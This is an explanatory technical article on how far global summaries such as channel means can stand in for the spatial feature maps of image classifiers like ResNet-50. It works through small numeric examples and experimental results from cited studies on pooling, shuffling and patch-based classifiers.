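# Interpreting image classifiers with and without spatial structure: when global summaries suffice

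## What does a global summary of a convolutional network leave out?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "garden spider" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that work on grids of numbers and roughly preserve the picture's layout. Interpretability researchers study what such a network has learned and how it arrives at its scores. Because the grids are large, they often start by replacing each one with a single number, usually its mean or maximum, which doesn't record where in the picture anything was. How much this loss matters depends on how the network uses location.

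### From pixels to class scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that makes a convenient example. He, Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1000 classes. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

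The first layer has 64 channels, each representing one learned feature. Each channel has a 7 by 7 grid of weights, called a spatial kernel, for each colour. For each channel, the layer places the kernels over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. It then moves two pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The results for one channel form a 112 by 112 grid of activations, called a feature map. The activations of all 64 channels at one grid position form a position vector, which describes the image at that position. Most interpretability methods work with channels, but *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses the position vector as its unit of analysis.

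Later layers treat the feature maps below them as the first layer treats the colours. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation of channel k at row u and column v is

a_k(u, v) = max(0, b_k + Σ_c Σ_(i,j) w_kc(i, j) · x_c(u + i, v + j))

where x_c is the feature map of channel c in the layer below, w_kc is the spatial kernel with which channel k reads it, and b_k is a constant. For a 3 by 3 kernel the offsets i and j run from −1 to 1. Arrangement, meaning where features lie relative to one another, can enter through this sum. Suppose one channel below responds to eyes and another to mouths. A kernel with its large weights in the top row for eyes, and another with its large weights in the bottom row for mouths, together produce a strong response to an eye above a mouth and a weak one to a mouth above an eye.

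Of the 49 convolutions on ResNet-50's main path, 32 have 1 by 1 kernels, which mix channels at one position and so cannot compare positions. The layers that can are the 7 by 7 convolution at the start, the sixteen 3 by 3 convolutions, and an early pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood.

Each of these steps widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the rule that a layer with a kernel k wide widens the field by (k − 1) times the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions on its input grid. A 3 by 3 kernel therefore adds 8 pixels on the 56 by 56 grid, where neighbours are 4 pixels apart, and 64 pixels on the last grid. Applying the rule to the layer list of He and colleagues gives these widths, the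 last of which matches the published figure for ResNet-50.

| After | Grid | Channels | Distance between neighbours (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| First group of blocks | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 35 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 99 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 1024 | 16 | 291 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 | 2048 | 32 | 483 |

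The receptive field is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, so every position on the final grid can in principle draw on the whole picture, but its actual reach is shorter. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of input pixels has a Gaussian profile and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

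The final grid holds 49 position vectors of 2048 numbers each. Global average pooling replaces each of the 2048 feature maps with its mean. For each of the 1000 classes, a linear layer then computes a weighted sum of those means, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced global average pooling. Earlier classifiers fed the final maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position and so can learn that a feature matters at the top left but not at the bottom right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the error was 11.59 per cent with a fully connected layer, 10.88 per cent after adding dropout (a remedy for overfitting), and 10.41 per cent with global average pooling. Lin, Chen and Yan wrote that the averaging "sums out the spatial information"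 and expected this to make the network more robust when an object moves in the frame.

The classifier uses a global summary only at the end. Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that the summary loses nothing there, because the image's logits equal the average of the logits that the linear layer would give at each position separately. The 3 by 3 kernels in earlier layers take whole feature maps as input, and a mean cannot replace those maps.

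### Two grids with the same mean

Consider two feature maps on a 3 by 3 grid.

```
   A            B
0  0  0      1  1  1
0  9  0      1  1  1
0  0  0      1  1  1
```

Both maps have a mean of 1. Map A might come from a channel that responds strongly to one small beak, and map B from a channel that responds faintly to texture everywhere. Suppose the next layer applies a kernel with 1 in the centre and −1/8 in the eight surrounding positions. This kernel gives 9 when centred on A and 0 when centred on B. The means alone don't show this difference, though it changes the next layer's output.

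Liu and Tung (2026), in *ConCA*, used the same contrast, a single peak against a uniform response, to criticise channel attention. Channel-attention modules compute one weight per channel from a summary of its map and multiply the map by that weight. *ConCA* supplements the mean with an entropy that measures how evenly the low activations spread over the grid. In the paper's comparison of summaries, accuracy rose slightly, from 51.96 per cent with the mean alone to 52.76 per cent with both numbers. The entropy also poorly separates the pair that motivates it, at about 2.08 for A and 2.20 for B, while the maximum separates them easily, at 9 and 1.

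### A ladder of descriptions

Several descriptions lie between a single mean and the complete map. From any one of them, we can compute every less detailed one, but never the reverse.

| Description of a layer | What it adds to the line above | A change it cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum of each channel | (starting point) | Any change that keeps the mean, or the maximum |
| Histogram of each channel | Extent | Independent shuffle |
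| Unordered collection of position vectors | Co-location | Joint shuffle |
| Map up to a shift | Arrangement | Moving the whole pattern |
| Full map | Absolute position | None |

A histogram records how many positions have each level of activation, which is enough to tell A from B. It shows a feature's extent, such as whether it responds strongly in one place or weakly in many. Some common summaries fall between the top two lines. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, compared four of them: the maximum, for peak strength; the minimum and maximum together, for range; the mean, for amount; and the mean with the standard deviation, for amount and spread. They noted that the minimum adds little after a layer that sets negative values to zero, because it is then usually zero, and that a small, strongly activating patch can dominate the maximum.

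Histograms describe each channel separately, so they lose co-location, meaning which channels are active at the same position. If a layer has channels for red, green, round and square, a picture of a red ball and a green cube activates each channel once. A picture of a green ball and a red cube does too, so the four histograms are the same for both pictures. The position vectors differ because only the first picture has a position that is both red and round.

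A collection of position vectors without their places still lacks their arrangement. It can show that an image contains an eye and a mouth, but not which is above the other. A map up to a shift restores the arrangement. It treats two grids as equal if sliding one of them as a whole produces the other (with some convention for what falls off the edge). It leaves out only the pattern's absolute position in the frame, which would distinguish a patch of blue at the top of a photograph from the same patch at the bottom.

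Two manipulations correspond to lines of the table and can be used to test a network against it. An independent shuffle permutes the positions of each feature map separately, which preserves every histogram but destroys both co-location and arrangement. A joint shuffle moves whole position vectors, so channels that were active together stay together and only their places change. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, used a joint shuffle to test whether classifiers exploit the arrangement of object parts. They preferred it to cutting up the image and rearranging the pieces, because cutting damages the parts and creates sharp artificial edges.

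The ladder always refers to one particular layer. A joint shuffle of the 7 by 7 grid preserves any spatial arrangement that earlier layers have already encoded in the channels. If one of the 2048 channels responds to complete faces, the relation between eye and mouth survives any shuffle at that layer, and even averaging over the grid. The same shuffle at the 56 by 56 grid, where a receptive field spans 35 pixels, might destroy that relation.

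### Why interpreters summarise

One reason to use global summaries is the number of activations. After its first group of blocks, ResNet-50 produces 56 × 56 × 256 activations, or 802,816 numbers, for each image. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images therefore produce about 40 billion. Keeping only the mean of each channel reduces the total to 12.8 million.

Images are harder to compare without a global summary. Suppose map C has a 9 in a corner and zeros elsewhere, so that it shows the same feature as A in a different place. The position-by-position Euclidean distance is about 12.7 between A and C, but only about 8.5 between A and the uniform map B. A method that groups images by the similarity of their full maps would therefore put the beak in the centre (A) with the faint texture (B) rather than with the beak in the corner (C). Bäuerle and colleagues also group images by similarity, but for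 convolutional layers they remove location first. They regard it as a confounding factor, since an animal is still an animal whether it appears at the top or bottom of the picture.

Other methods need a single number from each feature map. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels each channel with a word using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It runs a set of images through the classifier, takes the mean of the channel's feature map for each image, and picks the word whose CLIP scores across those images best match the means. The paper allows any function from a map to a number in place of the mean. Feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible, also needs a single quantity to maximise.

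*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) shows that averaging the wrong quantity can lose the edges that an edge filter detects. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 0, −5, 0. This output marks both edges of the bright bar, but its mean is zero. Away from the borders of an image, the positive and negative contributions always cancel, so the mean of an edge detector's raw output contains no information about edges. Setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents the cancellation.

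Global summaries rest on the expectation that shifting an object within an image should not change a classifier's output. Convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so an object that moves in the image also moves, at least roughly, on the feature maps, and the final average then removes the shift. This expectation justifies discarding only absolute position, which means going from the full map to the map up to a shift, one line up the table. A mean also discards arrangement, co-location and extent, which shift invariance does not justify.

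### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that spatial structure does not matter may mean that a classifier can solve the task without it, that a particular trained network does not use it, or that an explanation can leave it out. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

A network can use spatial arrangement even when its task does not require it. Suppose a dataset contains only faces and cars. Every face has an eye directly above a mouth, no car has either, and a layer marks eyes and mouths with 1 on a 7 by 7 grid. Network P takes the maximum of the eye channel as its score for "face". Network Q adds the eye activation at each position to the mouth activation one row below, subtracts 1, sets negative values to zero and takes the maximum over the grid. Both score 1 on every face and 0 on every car. The task can therefore be solved without arrangement,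 as P does, and accuracy on this dataset cannot show whether a network uses it. A joint shuffle reveals the difference because P's score never changes, while Q keeps its score on a face with one eye and one mouth only if the mouth lands directly under the eye, which has a probability of 1 in 56.

Some classifiers whose receptive fields cover only small patches of the image come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNet. Farahat and colleagues observe that this leaves open whether ordinary networks reach their answers in the same way.

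Whether an explanation can leave out spatial arrangement depends on its purpose. The explanation "Q outputs 'face' when an eye and a mouth are present" predicts Q's output on every picture in the dataset, so it is good enough for sorting more pictures of the same kind. It fails on an upside-down face, where it predicts "face" but Q returns 0.

An explanation can also need location when the computation it explains does not use it. ResNet-50's final average does not depend on where the evidence lies. Karjauv applied the linear layer at each position of the final grid, before the averaging, to the photographs of ImageNet-A, which were chosen because classifiers fail on them. The ResNet-50 in this test named the right class for 7.2 per cent of the images, yet the right class came top in at least one grid cell for 38.9 per cent. One cell is a lenient criterion, but the result suggests that in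 many of the failures the network had detected the object and the average then diluted the evidence. Someone who has only the channel means cannot tell these failures from those in which the network never detected the object.

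## When does a global summary lose nothing?

A summary of a layer loses nothing that matters to the output if it is enough to compute every class score. This is easiest to check at the end of a network, where pooling discards location by design. It is harder to check for earlier layers, because later operations may depend on information that a mean leaves out.

### Average pooling followed by a linear layer

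Suppose the final grid has three positions and two channels, one for thin legs and one for silk. The linear layer computes the "garden spider" score as twice the legs value plus the silk value, and the "spider web" score as three times the silk value minus the legs value.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Silk | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Garden spider | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
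| Spider web | −3 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

From the channel means alone, the linear layer gives 4 for the spider and 5 for the web. At the separate positions it gives the six scores in the lower rows, which also average to 4 and 5. This works for any grid, because the order of two sums makes no difference. With N positions, weights w_ck and a constant b_c, the logit of class c is

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · (1/N) Σ_(u,v) a_k(u, v) = (1/N) Σ_(u,v) [ b_c + Σ_k w_ck · a_k(u, v) ]

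The middle expression contains only channel means, and the last one averages a separate logit for each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) exchanged the sums this way in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to build class activation maps, which show how much each position adds to the score of a chosen class.

The equality doesn't hold for probabilities, because the softmax comes after the averaging. If spider and web were the only classes, the spider's probability for the whole image would be 27 per cent, while the average of the spider's probabilities at the three positions would be 33 per cent.

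Channel means determine the logits whatever comes after the pooling, because the pooling passes on nothing else. Splitting the logits into one share per position also requires a linear layer directly after the average, which some recent classifiers don't have. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext*, which implements the convolutional network ConvNeXt, puts a normalisation step in between. This step subtracts the mean of the averaged vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two positions have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is (2, 1), which the step turns into (1, −1). Normalising each position first gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0). An exact split is still possible if every position uses the standard deviation of the averaged vector instead of its own. This method doesn't work for PyTorch's version of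 MaxViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, because the average passes through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them.

Other networks end in global max pooling, which replaces each feature map with its largest value. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of GoogLeNet with average pooling and with max pooling, and found similar classification errors of 35.0 per cent and 35.6 per cent. Each version's logits can be computed from the summary it uses, whether means or maxima, but not from the other summary.

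### Convolutions without a nonlinearity

Now put a 3 by 3 convolution just before the average, with no nonlinearity after it. Let its input grid wrap around, so that the neighbour to the right of the last column is the first column. If x is the input map and y the output map, then

mean(y) = b + W · mean(x)

where b is the layer's constant and W is the sum of the nine kernel weights. As the kernel moves over the whole grid, each weight multiplies every activation exactly once, so it contributes its own value times the total activation. With several input channels these contributions add up. However many such layers follow one another, the channel means at the bottom determine those at the top. This is also why an edge filter's raw output averages to zero: its weights, −1 and 1, sum to zero.

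Most classifiers don't wrap their grids around. They surround them with zeros, which adds a correction for activations near the border:

mean(y) = b + W · mean(x) − (1/N) Σ_p m(p) · x(p)

Here p runs over the border positions, and m(p) is the sum of the kernel weights that would have multiplied x(p) at output positions off the grid. With a 3 by 3 kernel of ones and a 3 by 3 map that has a 9 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, all nine outputs are 9, so their mean is 9. If the 9 moves to a corner, only four outputs include it and the mean drops to 4, although the input mean is 1 in both cases. The border makes up 7 per cent of a 56 by 56 grid but 49 per cent of a 7 by 7 grid, so the correction can be large in late layers.

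Absolute position can influence the channel means of later layers through the same correction. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) argues that networks encode some information about position in the channels, so global average pooling does not remove all of it, contrary to a common assumption.

Convolutions with a stride of two also need an adjustment, because they multiply each input activation by only some of the kernel weights, depending on whether the activation's row and column are odd or even. On a wrapped grid with an even number of rows and columns, four means per channel suffice, one for each combination of odd and even.

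### What the nonlinearity changes

ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can prevent the input mean from determining the output mean, even with one channel. Suppose a layer subtracts 1 from every activation and then applies ReLU. The map (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), while (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). Both inputs have a mean of 1, but their outputs have means of 0.5 and 0. A histogram would distinguish the inputs.

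Histograms can also fail when there are two channels. Let A and B be channels on a grid of two positions, and let a unit compute ReLU(A + B − 1) at each position.

| A | B | A + B − 1 | After ReLU | Mean after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each channel has one 1 and one 0 in both rows, so its mean and histogram are the same in both. The unit responds only when A and B are active at the same position (co-location). Before the ReLU, the unit's mean is 0 in both rows, as the linear rule predicts. The means differ after the ReLU because it removes the −1 that would have cancelled the 1.

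If a channel's values before ReLU are all positive or all negative across the grid, ReLU either leaves them unchanged or sets them all to zero, so the mean of the input still determines the mean of the output. If the values have mixed signs, the mean after ReLU is larger than ReLU of the mean, by an amount that depends on how the values spread around zero.

The unit above works at one position at a time, so its mean output depends on which position vectors occur and how often, but not on where they lie. The same is true of any number of 1 by 1 convolutions and ReLUs before the average. ResNet-50 ends this way, with its last 3 by 3 convolution followed by a 1 by 1 convolution, the addition of the last block's input, a ReLU, the average and the linear layer. A joint shuffle just after that 3 by 3 convolution therefore leaves every logit unchanged, provided the block's input undergoes the same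 shuffle. On the final 7 by 7 grid, even an independent shuffle leaves the logits unchanged. Shuffling at these points will therefore show no effect of arrangement in any ResNet-50, regardless of what it has learned.

Arrangement also matters when a kernel covers more than one position. Suppose a unit in a column of three positions adds A from the position above to B from the position below, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If A is 1 only at the top and B is 1 only at the bottom, the unit outputs 1 at the middle position. Exchanging A and B changes that output to 0, although the average of each over the column stays the same.

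| Position | A, B in the first column | Output | A, B after the exchange | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Both columns contain the same unordered collection of position vectors, (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the mean output is 1/3 before the exchange and 0 after it. If the column wraps around, the mean before the ReLU is −1/3 in both cases, so the difference again comes from the ReLU.

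We can predict this unit's mean output without the whole map, using an unordered collection of neighbourhoods, each three positions tall, because a neighbourhood contributes the same amount wherever it lies. For a 3 by 3 convolution, the collection consists of 3 by 3 patches, and for two such convolutions in a row, it consists of 5 by 5 patches. If a network's receptive fields cover only small parts of the image, a collection of image patches can suffice for the whole network. ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is wider than the image, so this argument doesn't justify replacing its input with a collection of smaller patches.

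### The general condition

Let x stand for all the activations at a layer, f(x) for the output that the rest of the network computes from them, and s(x) for a summary. The summary suffices if there is a function g such that

f(x) = g(s(x)) for every x

A global summary loses nothing when the network's output can be computed from that summary alone, which means that two grids with the same summary always lead to the same output. Each worked example uses a single pair of grids that breaks this condition. The table gives a sufficient description for several ways a network can end, assuming that only the pooled values go on to the output.

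| What follows the layer | Description that suffices |
|---|---|
| Average | Mean of each channel |
| Maximum over the grid | Maximum of each channel |
| Linear convolution with wrap-around, average | Mean of each channel |
| Linear convolution with zero padding, average | Mean of each channel and its activations along the border |
| Subtraction of a constant in each channel, ReLU, average | Histogram of each channel |
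| 1 by 1 convolution, ReLU, average | Unordered collection of position vectors |
| 3 by 3 convolution with wrap-around, ReLU, average | Unordered collection of 3 by 3 patches |

"For every x" is a strict requirement because it includes grids that a trained network may never produce. Suppose A and B are equal at every position in every image of a dataset. The unit ReLU(A + B − 1) then computes ReLU(2A − 1), so the histogram of A determines its mean output, even though histograms don't suffice in general. An interpreter could verify this on thousands of images from the dataset and still be wrong about a new image in which A and B occur at different positions. A claim of sufficiency therefore needs either an argument from the architecture or a statement of which images it covers.

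A path to the output is also easy to overlook. In channel attention, the channel means often suffice for computing each map's weight, but the module passes on the whole map, and later layers can still use its spatial structure. Training results are weak evidence of how much using only the means degrades the weight. Liu and Tung trained ResNet-18 from scratch on six datasets of closely related classes, such as bird species. Adding an attention module that uses only means lowered the average score by 5.34 percentage points for one module and 2.34 for another. But a module that also received each map's maximum and entropy did about as badly as the worse of the two, so the information missing from the means can't fully explain the drop.

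### Exact for the score, insufficient for the explanation

The condition also applies to questions about a network if f(x) stands for the answer instead of the class score. In the three-position example, "spider web" wins at the image level by 5 to 4. Suppose the photograph shows a spider and we want to know whether the network recognised it anywhere. It did at position 1, where the spider scores 6 and the web scores −3. Now replace the two maps with uniform ones that have 1 for legs and 2 for silk at every position. "Spider web" then wins by 5 to 4 everywhere, so the network recognises the spider nowhere. The means and logits are the same as before, so no function of the means can distinguish the two cases.

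Karjauv interprets average pooling as a form of multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. Here the image is the bag and the position vectors are the items. The label "garden spider" doesn't specify which positions show the spider, so training has to use the average. In classic multiple-instance learning, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is, but averaging is a poor way to test for that. Suppose the spider's logit is 10 at one of 49 positions and 0 at the rest, while the web's is 1 everywhere. The spider's average is about 0.2 and the web's is 1, so the web gets the higher score.

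*LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) derives an alternative that works more like "or". It starts from a softmax over all pairs of class and position and adds up each class's probabilities over the positions. The logit that reproduces this total for class c is

z_c = log Σ_(u,v) exp z_c(u, v)

With the same numbers, this gives about 10.0 for the spider and 4.9 for the web. The result is always larger than the highest logit on the grid, so weak responses elsewhere can't dilute a strong one.

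The multiple-instance interpretation treats positions as separate items. This is only approximately true, because receptive fields overlap and neighbouring position vectors therefore encode much of the same image content. Karjauv uses the independence of positions as a working assumption.

### What the positions of real classifiers contain

Karjauv tested the per-position readout on five classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, Swin is a transformer, which uses attention to exchange information between positions, and MaxViT is the hybrid described above. All five end in a 7 by 7 grid of cells. ImageNet's validation images come with bounding boxes around the labelled objects, and Karjauv counted a cell as part of the object if any of it fell inside a box. In the table, "detected" is the percentage of images in which the right class came top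 in at least one object cell, and "localised" is the percentage of object cells in which it came top. The last two columns cover ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs. It has no boxes, so any cell counts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Detected | Localised | ImageNet-A accuracy | Right class in any cell, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
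| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 17.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 23.3 | 56.9 |

For ConvNeXt and MaxViT, the readout probably doesn't split the logits exactly. Karjauv took his models from the timm library, whose release notes, on PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models* page, list the same "NormMlpClassifierHead" for both. The name suggests that the head includes a normalisation step like the one in PyTorch's versions of these models.

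The detection rates are high for every model, but ResNet-50 predicts the right class in only a third of the object cells, partly because the boxes include background at the corners and edges. This low share also means that a few cells may contribute much of the image's score.

To check whether the object cells relied on their surroundings, Karjauv covered everything outside the boxes. ResNet-50's localisation rate only fell from 33.7 to 33.5 per cent, so its object cells seem to depend mainly on the object. In the original images, at least one of its background cells named the right class in 34.5 per cent of cases, compared with 28.7 per cent when Karjauv covered the object instead. For Swin, the rate fell from 89.2 to 35.8 per cent. Attention apparently carries evidence from the object into the background cells, so a high score in one of Swin's cells doesn't mean that the object is there.

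Covering an object can itself mislead a network. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 correctly labelled the cells around the spider "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when a mask hid the animal. Karjauv then removed the spider with an image generator. ResNet-50 again labelled the web cells correctly, but some switched to "garden spider" when he added the same mask. This is a single image, but it shows why the 28.7 per cent may overstate how often real context alone leads ResNet-50 to the right class.

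Zhou and colleagues tested location more strictly, by drawing a box around the brightest region of a class activation map. Channel means alone can't produce such a box. An image counted as correct if one of five guesses matched the labelled object in both class and box. GoogLeNet with average pooling, trained without boxes, failed on 43.0 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, while the max-pooling version failed on 45.3 per cent. According to Zhou and colleagues, average pooling did better because an average rises with every part of the object that the network finds, whereas a maximum depends only on the most distinctive part.

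### Does averaging cause the failures on ImageNet-A?

ResNet-50 misclassified 92.8 per cent of the ImageNet-A photographs. In between 34 and 42 per cent of these failures, the correct class ranked first in at least one cell. The lower figure assumes that every correctly classified image also had such a cell. Karjauv attributes many of these errors to the averaging, but his measure is lenient in several ways.

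With 49 cells, the right class can come top in at least one by chance. If every cell picked a class independently and at random, this would happen in about 5 per cent of images with 1000 classes, and in about 22 per cent with 200. ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes, and *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) scores it on the outputs for those classes alone. Karjauv doesn't state which set he used. Real cells overlap and tend to agree with their neighbours, so luck probably accounts for less than these figures suggest, but 38.9 per cent is a much weaker result if the baseline is 22 per cent rather than 5. A better baseline would be how often some other plausible class, absent from the picture, comes top in at least one cell.

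The way the photographs were chosen also widens the gap. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each candidate image. They removed the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15 per cent confidence. The filter selects for failure at the image level, but not for failure in every cell. Any other measure only loosely related to image-level accuracy would look better on such a set. Karjauv's ResNet-50 evidently wasn't used in the filter, since either of those two networks would score close to zero. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the failures carry over to other networks.

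Channel means also hold more information than the accuracy figure reflects. The right class is among ResNet-50's five highest image-level logits for 24.8 per cent of ImageNet-A, which closes more than half the gap between 7.2 and 38.9 per cent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the top five include the right class for 95.1 per cent of images, slightly more often than at least one object cell predicts it.

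ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so we can't use them to check whether a correct cell is responding to the object or might be responding to the background. Hendrycks and colleagues, who looked through tens of thousands of candidate images, noticed that classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. These associations cause errors when the background suggests a different class, but they can also make a cell correct even though it doesn't contain the object.

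Different pooling would not necessarily correct the prediction for an image with a correct cell, either. In the three-position example, "spider" has the highest score at position 1, with 6, but "spider web" reaches 9 elsewhere, so taking each class's maximum over the grid would still give "spider web". The log-sum formula would too, with 6.1 for the spider and 9.7 for the web. Picking the one correct cell would require already knowing the answer, so ResNet-50 could not reach the 38.9 per cent by replacing its average.

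The readout becomes less informative when the layers after the average are nonlinear. Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet, one with the usual linear layer and one with a small three-layer network instead. Accuracy was similar, at 70.5 and 71.4 per cent, but the localisation rate fell from 52.8 to 16.3 per cent. He suggests that the three-layer version may combine features that occur together only in the average. If one part of a dog activates a channel at one position and another part activates a different channel elsewhere, the averaged vector contains both, but no single position's vector does. An interpreter who looked only at individual positions would miss evidence that the average preserves.

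A synthetic experiment gives clearer evidence that averaging can hide what a network has learned. Karjauv generated pictures with three, four or five geometric symbols from 20 classes and labelled each picture with one of its symbols at random. A network that recognised every symbol would still have to guess which one was the label, and would be right 26.1 per cent of the time on average. ResNet-18 reached about 26 per cent. At individual positions, it named a symbol that was there in 94 per cent of the cells that contained one. A network that recognised only about a quarter of the pictures, but guessed their labels perfectly, could have had the same image-level accuracy.

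## How accurately can images be classified without spatial arrangement?

A network that cannot compare parts of an image more than 33 pixels apart still correctly classifies 61 per cent of photographs into ImageNet's 1000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 of the same period reaches about 75 per cent.

Image classifiers that ignore spatial arrangement are older than deep learning. Bag-of-features classifiers grouped small image features into a vocabulary of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred in a picture, and classified the picture from the counts. The best of them reached a top-5 accuracy of up to 75 per cent on ImageNet, which means the correct class was among their five guesses for up to 75 per cent of images, according to *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019).

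### Pooling and shuffling the features of a trained network

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) ran an early test on a convolutional network in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, trained normally on ImageNet. A linear classifier used the activations of each layer to recognise 20 kinds of object in the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. It received either the full feature maps, the maximum of each map, or shuffled maps. The shuffle applied the same permutation to all of an image's maps, and a different permutation to each image. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when images that contain an object rank above images that don't.

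| AlexNet layer | Full maps | Joint shuffle | Maximum of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

At layer 5, which has a 6 by 6 grid, keeping only the maxima lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while setting every positive activation to 1 and leaving it in place lowered it by 4.8 points. On ImageNet, accuracy was 41.5 per cent with the layer 5 maxima and 43.2 per cent with the full maps. At layers 3 and 4, the maxima gave higher accuracy than the full maps, probably because the classifier had far fewer weights to fit on only 5000 training images.

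The shuffled maps did worse than the maxima at every layer, although a joint shuffle preserves every maximum. This is probably because the classifier is linear. It has a separate weight for each channel at each position, but random shuffling makes the positions interchangeable. The best solution is then to give each channel the same weight at every position, which amounts to using the channel means, and any differences the classifier learns between positions are noise. It also can't use co-location, which the shuffle preserves. The shuffled scores therefore understate how well a more flexible classifier could do without spatial arrangement.

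Performance fell much more on object detection, which requires a box around each object. Keeping only the maxima of layer 5 lowered the score from 47.6 to 25.4. The detector scored crops that another algorithm had proposed, so it had to distinguish a crop that fits the object from one that is too large, and a maximum may be the same for both.

Agrawal and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a normally trained AlexNet fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. Their result shows that the channels of layer 5 carry most of the information needed for classification, even without positions. AlexNet passes this layer's output to fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently, but the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

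### Classifiers that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge built networks that cannot use long-range spatial arrangement. Their BagNets replace most of the 3 by 3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 convolutions, which limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network computes 2048 features for each patch of that size, and a linear layer turns them into 1000 logits. The network then averages these over all patches to get the logits for the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with averaging and a linear layer, but each position it averages over can draw on far more of the image.

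A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2 per cent of the input image. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi and colleagues (2025) list accuracies of 41.38 per cent for patches 9 pixels wide, 55.08 per cent for 17 and 61.28 per cent for 33. Brendel and Bethge report top-5 accuracies of 80.5 per cent for patches 17 pixels wide, which matches AlexNet, and 87.6 per cent for 33.

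These numbers don't measure the value of arrangement alone. Patches contain some arrangement, since a bird's eye and beak can fit into 33 pixels. Averaging the logits discards the arrangement of the patches, but it also prevents any patch from changing what another contributes. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. A classifier that checked for wheels and a saddle anywhere in the image would still ignore arrangement, and it might do better. The 61 per cent is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy possible without arrangement beyond 33 pixels.

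Larger patches contain more image content as well as more spatial arrangement. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) separates the effect of patch size from that of patch number. With 224-pixel patches, reducing the number per photograph from 256 to 4 lowered accuracy only from 91.5 to 88.8 per cent. Larger patches raised accuracy even though fewer fitted into each photograph, but using the whole photograph as a single patch lowered it. Bark is mostly texture, so the result may not apply to objects with distinctive parts.

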